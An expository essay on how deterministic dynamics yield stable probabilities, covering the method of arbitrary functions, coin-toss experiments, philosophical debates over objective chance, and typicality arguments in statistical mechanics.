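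Bouleau gives the exact condition for this, which concerns only the speeds. The average of e^(*iuX*) must tend to zero as *u* grows, which is true whenever *X* has a density. The asteroids could therefore all have started in the same place, as long as their speeds differed. If they did, and their speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 orbits per year, their density around the circle is within 1.5% of flat after 25 years and within one part in a hundred million after 50. Bouleau also proves that the angle is independent of *X* and *Y* in the limit, so measurements of an asteroid's speed and starting point to any fixed precision eventually become useless for predicting where it is.

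There are exceptions here too. For any date, one can choose each asteroid's starting angle to suit its speed, so that they all line up on that date. Poincaré worked out that they would have to start along a tightly wound spiral, and that they would be scattered again a few years after lining up. The theorem does not rule out such a start. Poincaré reasonably dismissed it because he saw no sufficient reason for an unknown cause to have produced a curve so regular and yet so complicated.

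Eduardo Engel brought many of these results together in a 1992 book and worked out how fast the distributions converge. One bound on the rate is easy to derive. If *X* is in turns per unit of time and its density has total variation *V*, multiplying *X* by *t* makes the density curve *t* times wider and *t* times lower, so its total variation falls to *V*/*t*. Wrapping the curve around the circle adds its pieces together, which cannot increase the total variation. The wrapped curve has an average height of 1, so its height is within *V*/*t* of 1 everywhere.

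*Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (Bonds, Burson and colleagues, 2024) applies Engel's theorem to a simplified model of a quantum measurement with two possible results. It treats a small disturbance in the apparatus as random. For a wide class of probability densities over that disturbance, the model gives the standard quantum probabilities, even when the two results are not equally likely. The derivation works only in the limit of long times and a vanishing Planck's constant.

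### Stretching again at every step

The doubling map, *x* → 2*x* mod 1, also stretches a density and wraps it around, but it does so at every step. A number that is at *x* now was at either *x*/2 or (*x* + 1)/2 one step earlier. If the old density was *f*, the new one is therefore

*f*₁(*x*) = ½[*f*(*x*/2) + *f*((*x* + 1)/2)].

As *x* runs from 0 to 1, the first term traces the left half of the old curve and the second term traces the right half. The variations of the two halves add up to no more than *V*, and the factor of ½ cuts this to *V*/2. Each further step halves the limit again. Since a density on this interval has an average height of 1, it cannot stray from 1 by more than its own variation, so after *n* steps

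|*f*ₙ(*x*) − 1| ≤ *V*/2ⁿ.

The previous section's uniform density on the numbers below 1/8 becomes exactly flat after three steps. The table follows a density that starts out rising steadily from 0 to 2 across the interval. It approaches flatness but never becomes exactly flat.

| Steps | P(right half), rising density |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.5625 |
| 3 | 0.5313 |
| 10 | 0.5002 |

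The stretching that ruins a precise forecast also flattens the density. It does so much faster here than for the asteroids, where the bound *V*/*t* halves only when the elapsed time doubles. In other chaotic systems the density may settle into a shape that isn't flat. Lorenz's temperature equation, for example, moves smooth densities towards its physical measure, which gives more probability to temperatures near the two ends of the scale. Butterfield calls a system statistically stable if a whole class of starting densities converges on the same final one.

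### Is chaos what does the work?

The wheel shows that different starting conditions can give the same odds without chaos. The gap between two spins with slightly different starting speeds grows in proportion to time, not exponentially, so the Lyapunov exponent is zero. The gap between two asteroids grows the same way. Ten turns are enough to spread spins with a small range of starting speeds over many sectors.

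Full mixing isn't necessary either. A fast asteroid stays fast forever, so the odds for the system's complete state always depend on the starting conditions. Poincaré asked only about the asteroid's position, and the odds for that depend less and less on the starting conditions as time passes.

Chaos is not sufficient either. If we cut the interval from 0 to 1 in half and give each half its own doubling map, numbers never leave the half they start in. Small errors still double at every step, and the Lyapunov exponent is still ln 2. But a smooth density that starts with 70% of its area on the left will always have 70% there, and one that starts with 40% will keep 40%. The method therefore gives reliable odds for where a number lies within its half, but not for which half it is in, because the motion preserves the starting density's split between the halves.

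Very different starting conditions give the same odds when the dynamics spread every small range of starting states over the outcomes in the same proportions. Exponential growth of errors can do this quickly, but not if the outcome depends on a quantity that the system conserves. Looking for such quantities is therefore more useful than calculating a Lyapunov exponent when deciding whether a stochastic model is justified.

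### What 350,757 coin tosses showed

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller applied the method to a coin that spins about a horizontal axis through its centre. Its upward speed *u* and its rate of spin ω determine the outcome. A coin thrown upward at 2.45 metres per second and spinning at 40 turns per second stays in the air for half a second, makes twenty complete turns and lands on the side that started up. Adding one turn per second to the spin, or 6 centimetres per second to the upward speed, adds half a turn and reverses the result.

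On a graph of ω against *u*, heads and tails form alternating strips along hyperbolas. The strips get thinner as the toss gets more vigorous, so heads and tails approach equal probability for any continuous probability density of starting conditions. By the bell-curve formula, a person whose rate of spin varied by only about one turn per second would toss this coin almost fairly.

Most people don't spin a coin so neatly. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery extended Keller's model to coins that wobble. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains the geometry using an arrow that sticks straight out of the coin's upper face. During the flight, the arrow circles around the fixed direction of the coin's angular momentum and keeps a constant angle ψ to it. In Keller's toss ψ is 90 degrees, and the arrow points upward for half of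 each circuit. If ψ is smaller, the circle shifts towards the side that started up. For a coin that starts flat, the fraction of each circuit with that side up is

½ + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

when ψ is between 45 and 90 degrees. At 80 degrees it is 51%. Below 45 degrees the coin never turns over at all, however busy it looks in the air.

Tossing a coin harder doesn't make the odds even, as Diaconis told Science News. A faster spin makes the strips thinner, which brings the odds closer to the strike ratio, but when the coin wobbles, the strike ratio for the starting side is more than one half. The three researchers used high-speed film of 27 tosses to predict that a coin lands on the side it started on about 51% of the time, a bias that can't be inferred from the coin's symmetry alone.

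Testing such a small effect takes many tosses. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) had 48 people toss coins of 44 kinds a total of 350,757 times, some of them in sessions that lasted up to twelve hours. The tossers caught the coins by hand, filmed themselves, and worked in runs of about a hundred tosses. Each run began with a randomly chosen side up, and every later toss started with whichever side had just landed up.

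The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%. That is about 2,700 more than half, an excess nine times the standard deviation expected from fair tosses. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, with almost no difference between coins.

The individual results also fit the theory. Most people were within two or three percentage points of 50%, as expected if each person's tosses were spread over many thin strips. A person who could keep every toss within a single strip would get the same result almost every time. The model allows a bias towards the starting side but never away from it. For ten people, the coin landed on the starting side less than half of the time, but sampling error could explain each of these results. One person got the starting side on 60% of 2,800 tosses. By the formula above, that would require ψ to be about 61 degrees, which would be a very clumsy toss.

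The bias also shrank with practice. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that it began at about 1.5 percentage points and might nearly vanish after 10,000 tosses. People may learn to toss with less wobble, although tiredness or fading attention could also explain the decline. The tossers, nearly all of them co-authors, knew the hypothesis, and some might have influenced their results, though the researchers consider this unlikely. Leaving out the four people with the largest biases lowers the overall figure to 50.6%, still about seven standard deviations above one half.

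The coin resembles the doubling map with two separate halves, because ψ stays the same throughout the flight. The method removes the influence of a person's exact speed and spin, but not of how much they tend to wobble the coin, so the odds of landing on the starting side differ between people. Someone who saw the starting side and bet a dollar on it a thousand times would win about 19 dollars on average, compared with the 27 that a casino makes from the same bets at single-zero roulette. Hiding the starting side, or choosing it at random, restores even odds between heads and tails however much the coin wobbles.

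## Where does the starting distribution come from?

The method of arbitrary functions turns a density over starting speeds into a probability of red at roulette, but it does not explain the density. The speeds may vary because the state of the croupier's muscles varies, but then that variation needs an explanation too. Rosenthal (2012), in *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces*, sums up the objection as "probabilities in—probabilities out".

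If every density gave the same odds, we could define the probability of red as the strike ratio and ignore the density.

### Why "arbitrary" is an exaggeration

Some densities give different odds. The previous section's croupier, whose speeds all fall in the red bands, is an extreme case. In a milder case, the density is three times as high over each red band as over the black band beside it, and the probability of red is three quarters. Strevens imagines a trickster who controls the wheel finely enough to achieve this. The theorem excludes the trickster only by assuming a smooth density. It gives no reason to call jagged densities improbable, because that would require a probability distribution over densities, which would itself need explaining.

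Smoothness also depends on how one measures the speeds, as in the earlier example of a speedometer that stretches the red bands. Rosenthal calls this reading "angular* velocity" and points out that a suitable distortion can give red any strike ratio. He considers this a deeper problem than the trickster. The trickster's density is jagged on the ordinary scale but smooth on one that stretches the red bands threefold.

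Most changes of scale make little difference. Squaring the speed or taking its logarithm stretches neighbouring bands equally to within 1%, so red still takes up very nearly half of every small range. A scale that favours one colour has to be fitted to the wheel's colouring. If the pointer moves by one sector, every red band becomes a black one, and a scale designed to favour red now favours black. Ordinary speed doesn't depend on where the pointer is. The philosopher Jill North argues that standard physical quantities are special because they allow the simplest formulation of physics, and Rosenthal thinks this is the most promising defence. It is a good reason to prefer ordinary speed, but it doesn't show that croupiers spread their speeds smoothly on that scale.

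### Counting the actual speeds

Strevens proposes to replace the probability distribution over speeds with facts about frequencies. For any long series of spins, such as all those that one person makes in a lifetime or all those on one wheel in a week, the number of spins in each narrow interval of speed can be plotted as a curve. He provisionally defines the probability of red as its strike ratio if the wheel is microconstant (so that red has a strike ratio) and this curve is smooth for nearly all long series of spins.

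But frequencies can be accidental, which Strevens illustrates with three universes. In the first, described earlier, 10,000 draws from a half-red urn are 90% red by a fluke. In the second, about half the draws from the same urn are red. In the third, the United States of Chimerica has 200 presidents in 800 years, and 20 of them are called James. Someone who equates probability with frequency must say that red has a probability of 90% in the first universe, and that a Chimerican president has a 10% probability of being called James. Strevens thinks that only the even split in the second universe reflects the nature of the process behind it.

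His test is to ask what would have happened in a long series of further trials. Another 500 draws from either urn would very likely have been about half red, so the even split passes the test, unlike the 90%.

Strevens defines "likely" in terms of possible worlds. A frequency passes the test only if the new draws themselves would show it in nearly all of the worlds that differ as little as possible from the actual one, and he suggests 95% as a reasonable meaning of "nearly all". Equating probability with overall frequency instead would let the fluke pass. If 500 more draws split evenly in the universe with the fluke, the overall share of red would still be 88%, so someone could insist that red would have remained very probable.

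The smoothness of the starting speeds has to pass the same test. Suppose a stranger had offered someone 100 dollars to toss a coin 500 times. The relevant possible worlds match the actual one until just before the offer. After that, the person's physical state, the timing of the tosses and the make of the coin determine the speeds. Strevens argues that nearly any actual state of a person, combined with nearly any feasible timing and any normal coin, would produce a smooth distribution of speeds. The curve may change shape as the person tires, but it stays smooth. This fact about human bodies explains why the actual distribution is smooth and why it would have been smooth in other circumstances.

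The final definition adds this robustness. Strevens leaves open whether the definition still requires actual smoothness. Dropping that requirement would allow heads to have a probability of one half in a world with only twenty coin tosses in its whole history, but a probability would then not always come with a record of frequencies that it helps to explain. Either way, red does not have a probability of one half on the trickster's wheel, because the definition covers only spins whose speeds arise in the usual way.

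Rosenthal and Werndl both object that "nearly all worlds" requires a way of weighing worlds. A suitable weighting can make any frequency look robust or fragile, so the problem of choosing a scale returns. Strevens replies that the ordinary measures of time and distance fit the way people use "likely". People confidently say that 500 tosses would likely give about half heads, without any view on whether the ways someone might have come to toss the coin have probabilities. This shows that his weighting need not be a hidden probability distribution, but it does less to show why what actually happens should match the weighting.

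Werndl's other objection is that a density fitted to a person's past spin speeds usually predicts their future speeds, which a mere record of past speeds could not do. Strevens can partly answer this, because the facts about the body that make smoothness robust also give us reason to expect a smooth distribution of speeds next month. It may not be the same distribution, but the odds of red don't require it to be.

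Strevens also argues that smoothness should be common because random disturbances tend to smooth out any distribution of initial conditions, as Filomeno summarises in *Stable regularities without governing laws?*. Very small disturbances are enough. Suppose a trickster aims every spin at the middle of a red band, but a tremor adds an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one band width, or 0.005 turns per second. The Fourier formula from the previous section then gives a probability of red within 0.005 of one half for every aim, and so for any mixture of aims.

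This argument weakens the assumption but doesn't remove it. The aims can have any distribution, however jagged, as long as the tremor has a smooth distribution that doesn't depend on the aim.

### Reading the odds off the space of states

Rosenthal wants to keep frequencies out of the definition altogether. He develops von Kries's idea of the *Spielraum*, the leeway or range, of the initial conditions. Let *S* be the space of possible initial states for a type of experiment, and let *S*ₐ be the part of it that leads to outcome *A*. Then *A* has probability *p* if

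size(*I* ∩ *S*ₐ) / size(*I*) ≈ *p*

for every interval *I* in *S* that is not too small. On the wheel, *p* is the strike ratio.

The vague phrase "not too small" has to stay because, by a theorem of Henri Lebesgue, the proportion of initial states in an interval that lead to a given outcome tends to 0 or 1 as the interval shrinks around almost any point. These probabilities also apply to types of experiment rather than single spins, because a single spin has only one initial state and so no range to measure.

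Werndl thinks the proposal cannot work, because someone could build a machine that always launches the wheel at a speed that leads to the same colour. The space of speeds would be unchanged, so Rosenthal's definition would still give that colour a probability of one half.

Rosenthal replies, with an argument that also goes back to von Kries, that something lawlike must produce a persistent jagged pattern of speeds, and that a proper description of the experiment should include that influence. In Werndl's example, the description should start earlier and cover the machine as well as the wheel. Nearly all initial states in this larger space lead to the colour that the machine was built to produce, so the definition now gives the right answer. If the larger space also has a jagged pattern, the description should start earlier still, and so on until it reaches what von Kries called a "primordial"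 space.

Rosenthal admits that this has drawbacks. The definition becomes hard to refute, since any counterexample can be answered by choosing an earlier initial state. It may also start an experiment at an odd point. The initial state of a die throw, for example, might have to include the gambler's whole body and surroundings at the moment of picking up the die. In a deterministic world, it is also unclear where to stop before the beginning of the universe, which is where accounts based on typicality start. Rosenthal concludes that how to turn ranges into a theory of probability remains very much an open question.

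### Credences that the dynamics bring together

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested instead treating the density as a person's credences about the starting speed, and *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances* (Myrvold, 2010) builds on his suggestion. This mostly answers the circularity objection, because people can have degrees of belief in a deterministic world. It still leaves unexplained why different people should end up with the same credence in red.

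Suppose Alice thinks all speeds between 1.8 and 2.2 turns per second are equally likely, while Bob's credences follow a bell curve centered on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. They disagree about the speed, but both their credences in red are within about 0.02 of one half, by the bound from the previous section.

In *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, Robertson and Franklin (2024) explain the idea with an example from Myrvold's 2021 book. A ball starts on a diagonal line, moves vertically to a parabola, then horizontally back to the diagonal, and repeats. This is a version of Lorenz's temperature equation. Zone B on the diagonal is twice as wide as zone A, so Bob says that the ball is twice as likely to be in B. Alice notices that any ball in B will be in A one step later. Bob's rule cannot hold at every step, because then the probability of B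 would at least double each time and soon exceed 1.

The density that the motion leaves unchanged is U-shaped, as it is for the temperature equation. A flat density and a bell curve both come close to it within five steps. Even if someone's hand shakes by only a nanometre when they place the ball, the ball is more likely to be in A than in B after 32 steps. By then, the U-shaped density can be used in place of almost anybody's credences about where the ball is. It would poorly describe the ball's starting position, because people may know a good deal about that, and it would be a poor guide to the past, because they may have records of it.

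Myrvold (2012), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, calls such probabilities "almost objective", or epistemic chances, because they depend on both beliefs and physics. They require credences that are not too "wiggly", so somebody who is convinced that the croupier aims for the red bands will not come to agree with Alice and Bob.

Myrvold thinks wiggly credences are unreasonable for anyone without evidence of such targeting. Rosenthal objects that this takes for granted which scale to use, since credences that are smooth in speed are wiggly in angular velocity. Werndl objects that credences can't explain how physical systems behave. Robertson and Franklin similarly worry that Myrvold's treatment of heat and mixing explains why people should expect milk to mix with coffee, but not why it does mix.

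Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If Alice and Bob unknowingly play at the trickster's wheel, they will both accept even-money bets on black and lose an average of fifty cents per dollar bet.

### Three meanings of "objective"

Strevens, Rosenthal and Myrvold all hold that the odds of red are objective in some sense, and that the dynamics help to make them so. The most thorough criticism of this view is de Canson's *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2022). She allows that the odds may be objective, but argues that the dynamics don't make them objective in any of three senses of the word.

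A probability can be objective in the sense that it describes something outside the mind, such as a frequency, rather than someone's credence. De Canson argues that the method can't establish that a probability is objective in this sense. The theorem is pure mathematics and involves only one probability function, over the starting speeds. Whether the result concerns frequencies or credences depends on which of them that function represents. Adding a separate function for the colours doesn't help, because someone would have to decide what that function represents too. She concludes that the method is irrelevant to whether real chances can exist in a deterministic world.

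A credence may be objective in the sense that it is open to correction. If Beth has a credence of 1/3 in red and Carl has a credence of 1/2 on the same evidence, objectivity in this sense means that at least one of them must be wrong. Myrvold holds that the dynamics make some values more correct than others. De Canson replies that Myrvold's argument depends on an extra principle, that credences ought to match epistemic chances. The dynamics help determine those chances, but the claim that credences ought to match them needs a separate justification.

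She then constructs a better argument of the same kind, and rejects that too. An urn contains six numbered balls, and the odd ones are white and the even ones blue. Someone who doesn't know that the colours match the numbers in this way has a credence of 0.1 in drawing each of balls 1, 3 and 5, and so 0.3 in drawing an odd number. A trusted source has told the same person that white and blue are equally likely, so they have a credence of 0.5 in drawing white. Drawing an odd number and drawing white are the same event, so these credences can't both be correct.

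A rumour about hidden brakes could cause someone to make the same mistake about the wheel, with a credence of 1/2 in the speeds that lead to black but only 1/3 in black. This is a mistake because nobody should have two different credences in one state of affairs. But that rule applies equally well to the urn, which has no relevant dynamics.

Finally, some authors call the odds objective because they are robust, meaning that the probabilities of the colours barely change when the probabilities of the speeds do. De Canson agrees that the method establishes robustness. But she denies that robustness is a kind of objectivity, because the later state of a chaotic system is still a fact even though it depends very delicately on the initial state. She also denies that robustness requires dynamics. In her view, it depends on many fine-grained states falling into a few coarse groups, as the numbered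 balls fall into two colours.

### How much of the criticism holds

Strevens can accept the argument about interpretation, since he says that the dynamics need a supplement. His definition adds facts about how people spin wheels. De Canson shows that the theorem alone is not a theory of chance, which leaves open whether the theorem and those facts together could be one. The dynamics also play two roles in Strevens's account, since friction fixes the bands and human physiology makes the distribution of spin speeds smooth.

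Her argument about interpretation affects Rosenthal even less, because his definition uses only proportions of states and contains no probability function over speeds that would need interpreting. The real difficulties for his account, which he raises himself, concern jagged patterns and the choice of scale.

Myrvold's best reply is that he relies on something that brings different starting credences close together, and the urn has nothing that does this. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.1 in each odd ball, while another has a credence of 1/6 in every ball. Both know the colours and are consistent, yet their credences in white are 0.3 and 0.5. Alice and Bob also start from different credences, but the wheel's narrow bands give them nearly the same credence in red.

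De Canson could reply that an urn with a thousand numbered balls in alternating colours would also work, since people whose credences varied gradually with the number would all give white a probability of about one half. This is correct, and it confirms that the theorem requires a certain structure rather than motion itself. But someone has to paint the balls in that pattern, whereas spinning the wheel faster narrows the bands without repainting it, and a chaotic system narrows its own bands at every step. The dynamics therefore explain why this structure exists in systems that nobody designed to have it. De Canson accepts something close to this when she says that the method is valuable because it shows that the dynamics of some systems produce robust odds.

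De Canson seems right that robustness does not make a probability objective. Robertson and Franklin disagree, and call Myrvold's probabilities objective because different people come to agree on them and because the probabilities hardly vary with the starting credences. They cite de Canson as a dissenter but do not answer her argument. The trickster's wheel supports her, because Alice and Bob's robust credence of one half does not match the frequency, even though they agree on it.

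### If only the predictions matter

A forecaster who wants reliable odds can ignore most of this dispute and rely on an argument de Canson describes, which requires no theory of chance. If the frequencies of a wheel's starting speeds vary smoothly enough, red will come up about half the time, and if credences ought to match frequencies, the right credence in red is one half. Werndl's view is close to a working forecaster's. She treats the starting distribution as a physical quantity that describes how a particular person prepares the system. This does little to answer the circularity objection, but a forecaster doesn't need to answer it.

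The choice of scale also stops mattering, because anyone who knows the trickster's density will predict 75% red on any scale.

The remaining question about the starting conditions is empirical, but we can investigate it without measuring them. Werndl points out that if the odds stay the same when different people prepare a system in different ways, the starting distributions are probably smooth. If they were jagged, slight changes in the preparation would change the odds. De Canson similarly concludes that scientists repeating an experiment don't need to reproduce the exact initial conditions if the outcome probabilities are robust and they run enough trials.

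Stable odds can have other causes. In another of Werndl's examples, a ball drops onto a single nail and bounces left or right equally often. Each outcome comes from a single wide range of starting positions, and the odds are even because the usual ways of dropping the ball are about equally likely to err in either direction. Holding the ball slightly to the left would change the odds completely.

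A forecaster who suspects a trickster can also interfere by moving the pointer. If red has probability *p* with the pointer in its usual place, it has probability 1 − *p* with the pointer one sector further on. Suppose the forecaster moves the pointer one sector on half of the spins, choosing which ones without regard to the speed and only after the croupier has released the wheel. The overall probability of red is then exactly one half, whatever the density of speeds.

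Without such a precaution, the forecast depends on whatever has kept the distribution of speeds smooth so far. A new croupier has much the same physiology as the old one, so the odds should stay the same. They might change if the casino installed a precise launching machine, even though the wheel, its paint and its strike ratio would be the same.

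## Can "nearly all initial conditions" do the work of probability?

Tracing the causes of a croupier's spin speeds eventually leads back to the initial state of the universe. A probability density over possible initial states would end the regress, but it is hard to say what such a density could mean, because the universe started only once and its initial state was not drawn at random. Some physicists and philosophers therefore make the weaker claim that nearly all possible initial states lead to wheels that stop on red about half the time.

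Lazarovici (2020), in *Typicality as a Way of Reasoning in Physics and Metaphysics*, calls a property *typical* within a set if nearly all members have it, and atypical if nearly none do. A thing is typical only with respect to some property. For example, the square root of 2 is a typical real number in that it is irrational, but atypical in that it solves an equation as simple as *x*² = 2.

A probability measure gives a number to every set of states, and anyone placing a bet cares whether that number is ½ or ¾. Typicality needs only a judgement that some sets are small enough to ignore. The mathematical physicist Sheldon Goldstein, whom Hubert (2020) quotes in *Reviving Frequentism*, holds that the difference between ½ and ¾ means nothing for a measure of typicality. The philosopher Tim Maudlin illustrates this with the Sahara, which he calls nearly all sand whether one goes by area, volume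 or weight. (Much of the real Sahara is rock, but the point stands.)

### How many starting numbers are exceptions?

The doubling map produces the binary digits of its starting number, and Lazarovici uses these digits as a model of coin tossing. Let *m* be the share of ones among the first *n* digits. For some starting numbers, *m* differs from ½ by more than a chosen amount ε. We can put an upper bound on the total length *L* of the set of these numbers without mentioning chance.

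Subtract ½ from every digit, so that each becomes +½ or −½. The square of any one of them is ¼. The product of two different ones is +¼ on half of the interval and −¼ on the other half, so it averages zero. The average of (*m* − ½)² over the whole interval is therefore *n* × ¼ divided by *n*², which is 1/(4*n*). The exceptions alone contribute at least *L*ε² to this average, so

*L* ≤ 1/(4*n*ε²).

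For 1,000 digits and an ε of 0.05, the exceptions fill at most a tenth of the interval. Counting the strings directly shows that the true figure is only 0.14%, the share with fewer than 450 ones or more than 550. For 10,000 digits, the bound is 1% and the true figure is about 10⁻²³.

The result hardly depends on using length as the measure. Suppose we instead weight the starting numbers by the density from an earlier section that rises steadily from 0 to 2. The right half of the interval then has a weight of ¾ rather than ½, so the two measures differ on the first digit. But the density never exceeds 2, so no set weighs more than twice its length. The exceptions for 1,000 digits therefore weigh at most 0.28%, and an even split is still typical.

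A steep enough density does change the result. Lazarovici considers the numbers below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, whose first 500 binary digits are all zeros. Nearly all of these have about three times as many zeros as ones in their first 1,000 digits. A uniform density over these numbers has a height of 2⁵⁰⁰, which makes the bound useless. After a million digits, however, nearly all of them have close to equal numbers of zeros and ones.

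### From gases to coin tosses

Ludwig Boltzmann used this kind of reasoning in the nineteenth century to explain why ice melts in a warm room but the water never refreezes there. Newton's laws allow both processes, because any motion they allow can also run in reverse. Boltzmann grouped together exact states that look the same at large scale, which is a form of coarse-graining, and compared the sizes of the groups. In a container with 10²⁴ gas molecules, nearly all arrangements have the same number of molecules in each half to within about one part in a trillion. If the gas starts out squeezed into the left half, it will spread through the whole container from nearly all of the exact states that fit this description.

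In 1992 Detlef Dürr, Goldstein and Nino Zanghì applied the idea to Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions and a wave function guides them. They proved that for nearly all initial arrangements of the particles, as measured by the squared magnitude of the wave function (the Born measure), measurements show the frequencies that quantum mechanics predicts.

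Hubert turns this approach into a definition of probability. Let *x* be the initial state of the universe, and let λ measure the size of sets of such states. An outcome of a repeatable process has probability *p* if, for every ε > 0,

λ(the frequency in *N* trials is within ε of *p*) → 1

as *N* grows. In other words, *p* is the long-run frequency in nearly all possible universes. He requires the trials to be uncorrelated, as the binary digits are.

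Older theories that defined probability as long-run frequency had trouble with trials that never take place. The philosopher Alan Hájek asks how a coin tossed only once would have landed on a second toss, and answers that there is no fact of the matter. Hubert replies that deterministic physics fixes how it would have landed. His definition also handles Werndl's example of a machine that always produces the same outcome, by giving that outcome a probability of 1. In practice, nobody can calculate a frequency from the initial state of the universe, so he accepts that people must rely on past records, symmetry and simplified models.

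The definition gives no probability to an event that happens only once, such as a particular election. Hubert leaves such cases to degrees of belief. For repeatable events, Lazarovici suggests that typical frequencies can guide beliefs about single trials, because someone who regularly bets on heads at worse than even odds will almost certainly lose money in the long run.

Decisions based on typical outcomes can also differ from those based on average outcomes. In one of Lazarovici's examples, a player's money doubles when a biased coin lands heads and halves when it lands tails. If heads comes up 40% of the time, the average holding grows by 10% a round. But a typical run of 1,000 rounds has about 400 doublings and 600 halvings, leaving roughly 2⁻²⁰⁰ of the original stake. A tiny share of very lucky runs accounts for the high average. Lazarovici concludes that nobody should agree to play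 all 1,000 rounds. This is sensible advice, but typicality cannot be used to decide whether to play a single round.

### Why this measure and not another?

The doubling map also has measures that make an uneven split typical. One such measure weights the starting numbers as if each digit were a one with probability 2/3, so the numbers that start with 1 have a total weight of 2/3 and those that start with 11 have a total weight of 4/9. By this measure, nearly all starting numbers have ones in two thirds of their places, and the numbers with an even split have a total weight of zero.

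Defenders of typicality often justify their choice of measure by pointing out that the dynamics preserve it. In *Probability and Typicality in Deterministic Physics*, Hemmo and Shenker object that this property is mathematically attractive but has no clear bearing on what will happen. The doubling map supports their objection, because it preserves both length and the two-thirds measure and is mixing with respect to both.

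In Hemmo and Shenker's view, the measure comes from experience. An experimenter releases many gases from the left halves of their containers and records how often each later condition occurs. Many measures on the space of states would reproduce these frequencies, and the experimenter picks a convenient one to predict the next gas. This measure is useful for prediction, but they argue that using it to explain the frequencies would be circular.

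The usual reply is that typicality doesn't require one exact measure. Maudlin writes that worries about finding the right one very nearly evaporate, since the same things will be typical under any measure that is not radically different. But this gives no reason to reject the two-thirds measure, which is radically different. Lazarovici considers it an abuse of language to call something typical on the basis of such a measure, but someone who started from the two-thirds measure could make the same objection to using length.

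His better argument is that if physicists could adjust the measure as freely as the laws, almost any laws would fit almost any observations. For example, some initial states of a Newtonian universe would produce the interference patterns that physicists see when they fire electrons through two slits. A physicist could therefore have saved Newton's theory by choosing a measure that makes those states typical, but nobody considers this a serious option.

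This is a good reason to keep the measure fixed, but it does not show why that measure should be ordinary volume. As Hemmo and Shenker say, part of the justification probably has to come from experience. But the circularity seems less serious than they suggest if a measure, once chosen, gives the right results for gases, coins and many other systems that were not used to choose it. Physicists support Newton's laws in much the same way.

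### Size is not enough without motion

If gas molecules never moved, nearly all possible arrangements would still be evenly spread, but a gas that started in the left half would stay there. The size of a set of states therefore cannot explain by itself why a system ends up in it.

Werndl and the philosopher Roman Frigg have pressed this objection. Badino's *How Typical!* sets out the argument they think is needed. It combines the claim that nearly all states are equilibrium states, in which the gas is evenly spread, with the claim that the dynamics typically give a system's path some property that takes it to equilibrium. The explanation depends mostly on that property, and defenders of typicality disagree about what it is.

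Badino also points out that "typically" has two meanings. Lottery tickets typically lose because there are many tickets and few prizes. Professional pianists typically have agile hands because of their training, and counting pianists would not explain this.

Hubert and Lazarovici can largely accept the objection, because the property they call typical already involves motion. They claim that nearly all states in the left half *lead to* an evenly spread gas. The bound for the doubling map likewise depends on how the map turns one starting number into a sequence of digits. For realistic systems, though, such claims are very hard to prove. Oscar Lanford proved one for a particular kind of gas, but only for a short time after it starts. Lazarovici adopts the name "fundamental theorem of statistical mechanics" for the general claim that nearly all suitable initial states of the universe produce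 the regularities we observe, though he admits it isn't literally a theorem.

### Why should our universe be typical?

Even if nearly all initial states lead to even odds, the actual one might be an exception. Hemmo and Shenker ask what justifies assuming that it isn't. If small measure meant low probability, the assumption would probably be true, but typicality was meant to avoid assigning probabilities to initial states.

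Lazarovici agrees that a small set of initial conditions need not be improbable. A skilled darts player often hits the bull's-eye, though it fills little of the board. He offers a rule of reasoning instead. If a theory makes an observed regularity typical, the regularity needs no further explanation. If the theory makes it atypical, scientists should look for a further explanation and, if they find none, revise or reject the theory. People follow this rule whenever they trust that the air in a room won't gather in the opposite corner. He does not claim that the rule must succeed, since careful scientists in an atypical universe would arrive at the wrong laws.

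Ordinary probability needs a similar rule for ignoring very unlikely events, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ can still happen. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested that people ignore probabilities below about 10⁻⁶ in everyday life, 10⁻¹⁵ for events on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ for the cosmos. Typicality doesn't remove this difficulty, but it is no worse than ordinary probability in this respect.

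Hemmo and Shenker would rather just assume that the universe began in one of the states that produce the observed frequencies. This is simpler, but if scientists could always assume the initial state they needed, they would have little reason to reject a theory, because nearly any theory has some initial state that fits the evidence.

Another problem with the rule is that every state is atypical in some respect. Hardly any possible universes have exactly as many stars in the Milky Way as ours, but astronomers don't treat this as evidence against their theories. Lazarovici therefore says that an atypical fact needs an explanation only if a typical alternative was possible. Any exact number of stars would have been atypical, so the actual number doesn't need one. Getting 900 heads in 1,000 coin tosses would need one, because a roughly even split would have been typical. This criterion works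 well in clear cases, but scientists must still decide which properties to consider.

### What a program can single out

Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, want to make it a law of physics that the universe's initial state is typical, so they need a precise definition of "typical". They can't define a typical state as one that lies outside every set of measure zero, because every possible state belongs to the set that contains only that state, which has measure zero.

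One solution is to count only the sets that a computer program can pick out, using a definition Per Martin-Löf published in 1966. For numbers between 0 and 1, a Martin-Löf test is a program that takes a whole number *n* and lists intervals, perhaps endlessly, with a total length of at most 1/2ⁿ. A number fails the test if the listed intervals cover it for every *n*. For example, a program can list the intervals containing the numbers whose binary digits are zero in the first *n* even places. These intervals have a total length of 1/2ⁿ, and a number fails the test if it has a zero in every even place.

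A number is *Martin-Löf random* if it passes every such test. Any number whose digits a program can print, such as one third or the square root of ½, fails because a program can list shorter and shorter intervals around it. Nearly all numbers pass. Programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so there are only as many tests as whole numbers, and the numbers that fail at least one test have a total length of zero.

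In every Martin-Löf random number, the share of ones among the binary digits approaches one half. Any program that prints the first *n* digits must be at least *n* digits long, minus a fixed constant, and no computable strategy for betting on the digits can win without limit. *Typical = Random* (Landsman, 2023) proposes replacing statements about "almost every" state with statements about every random state.

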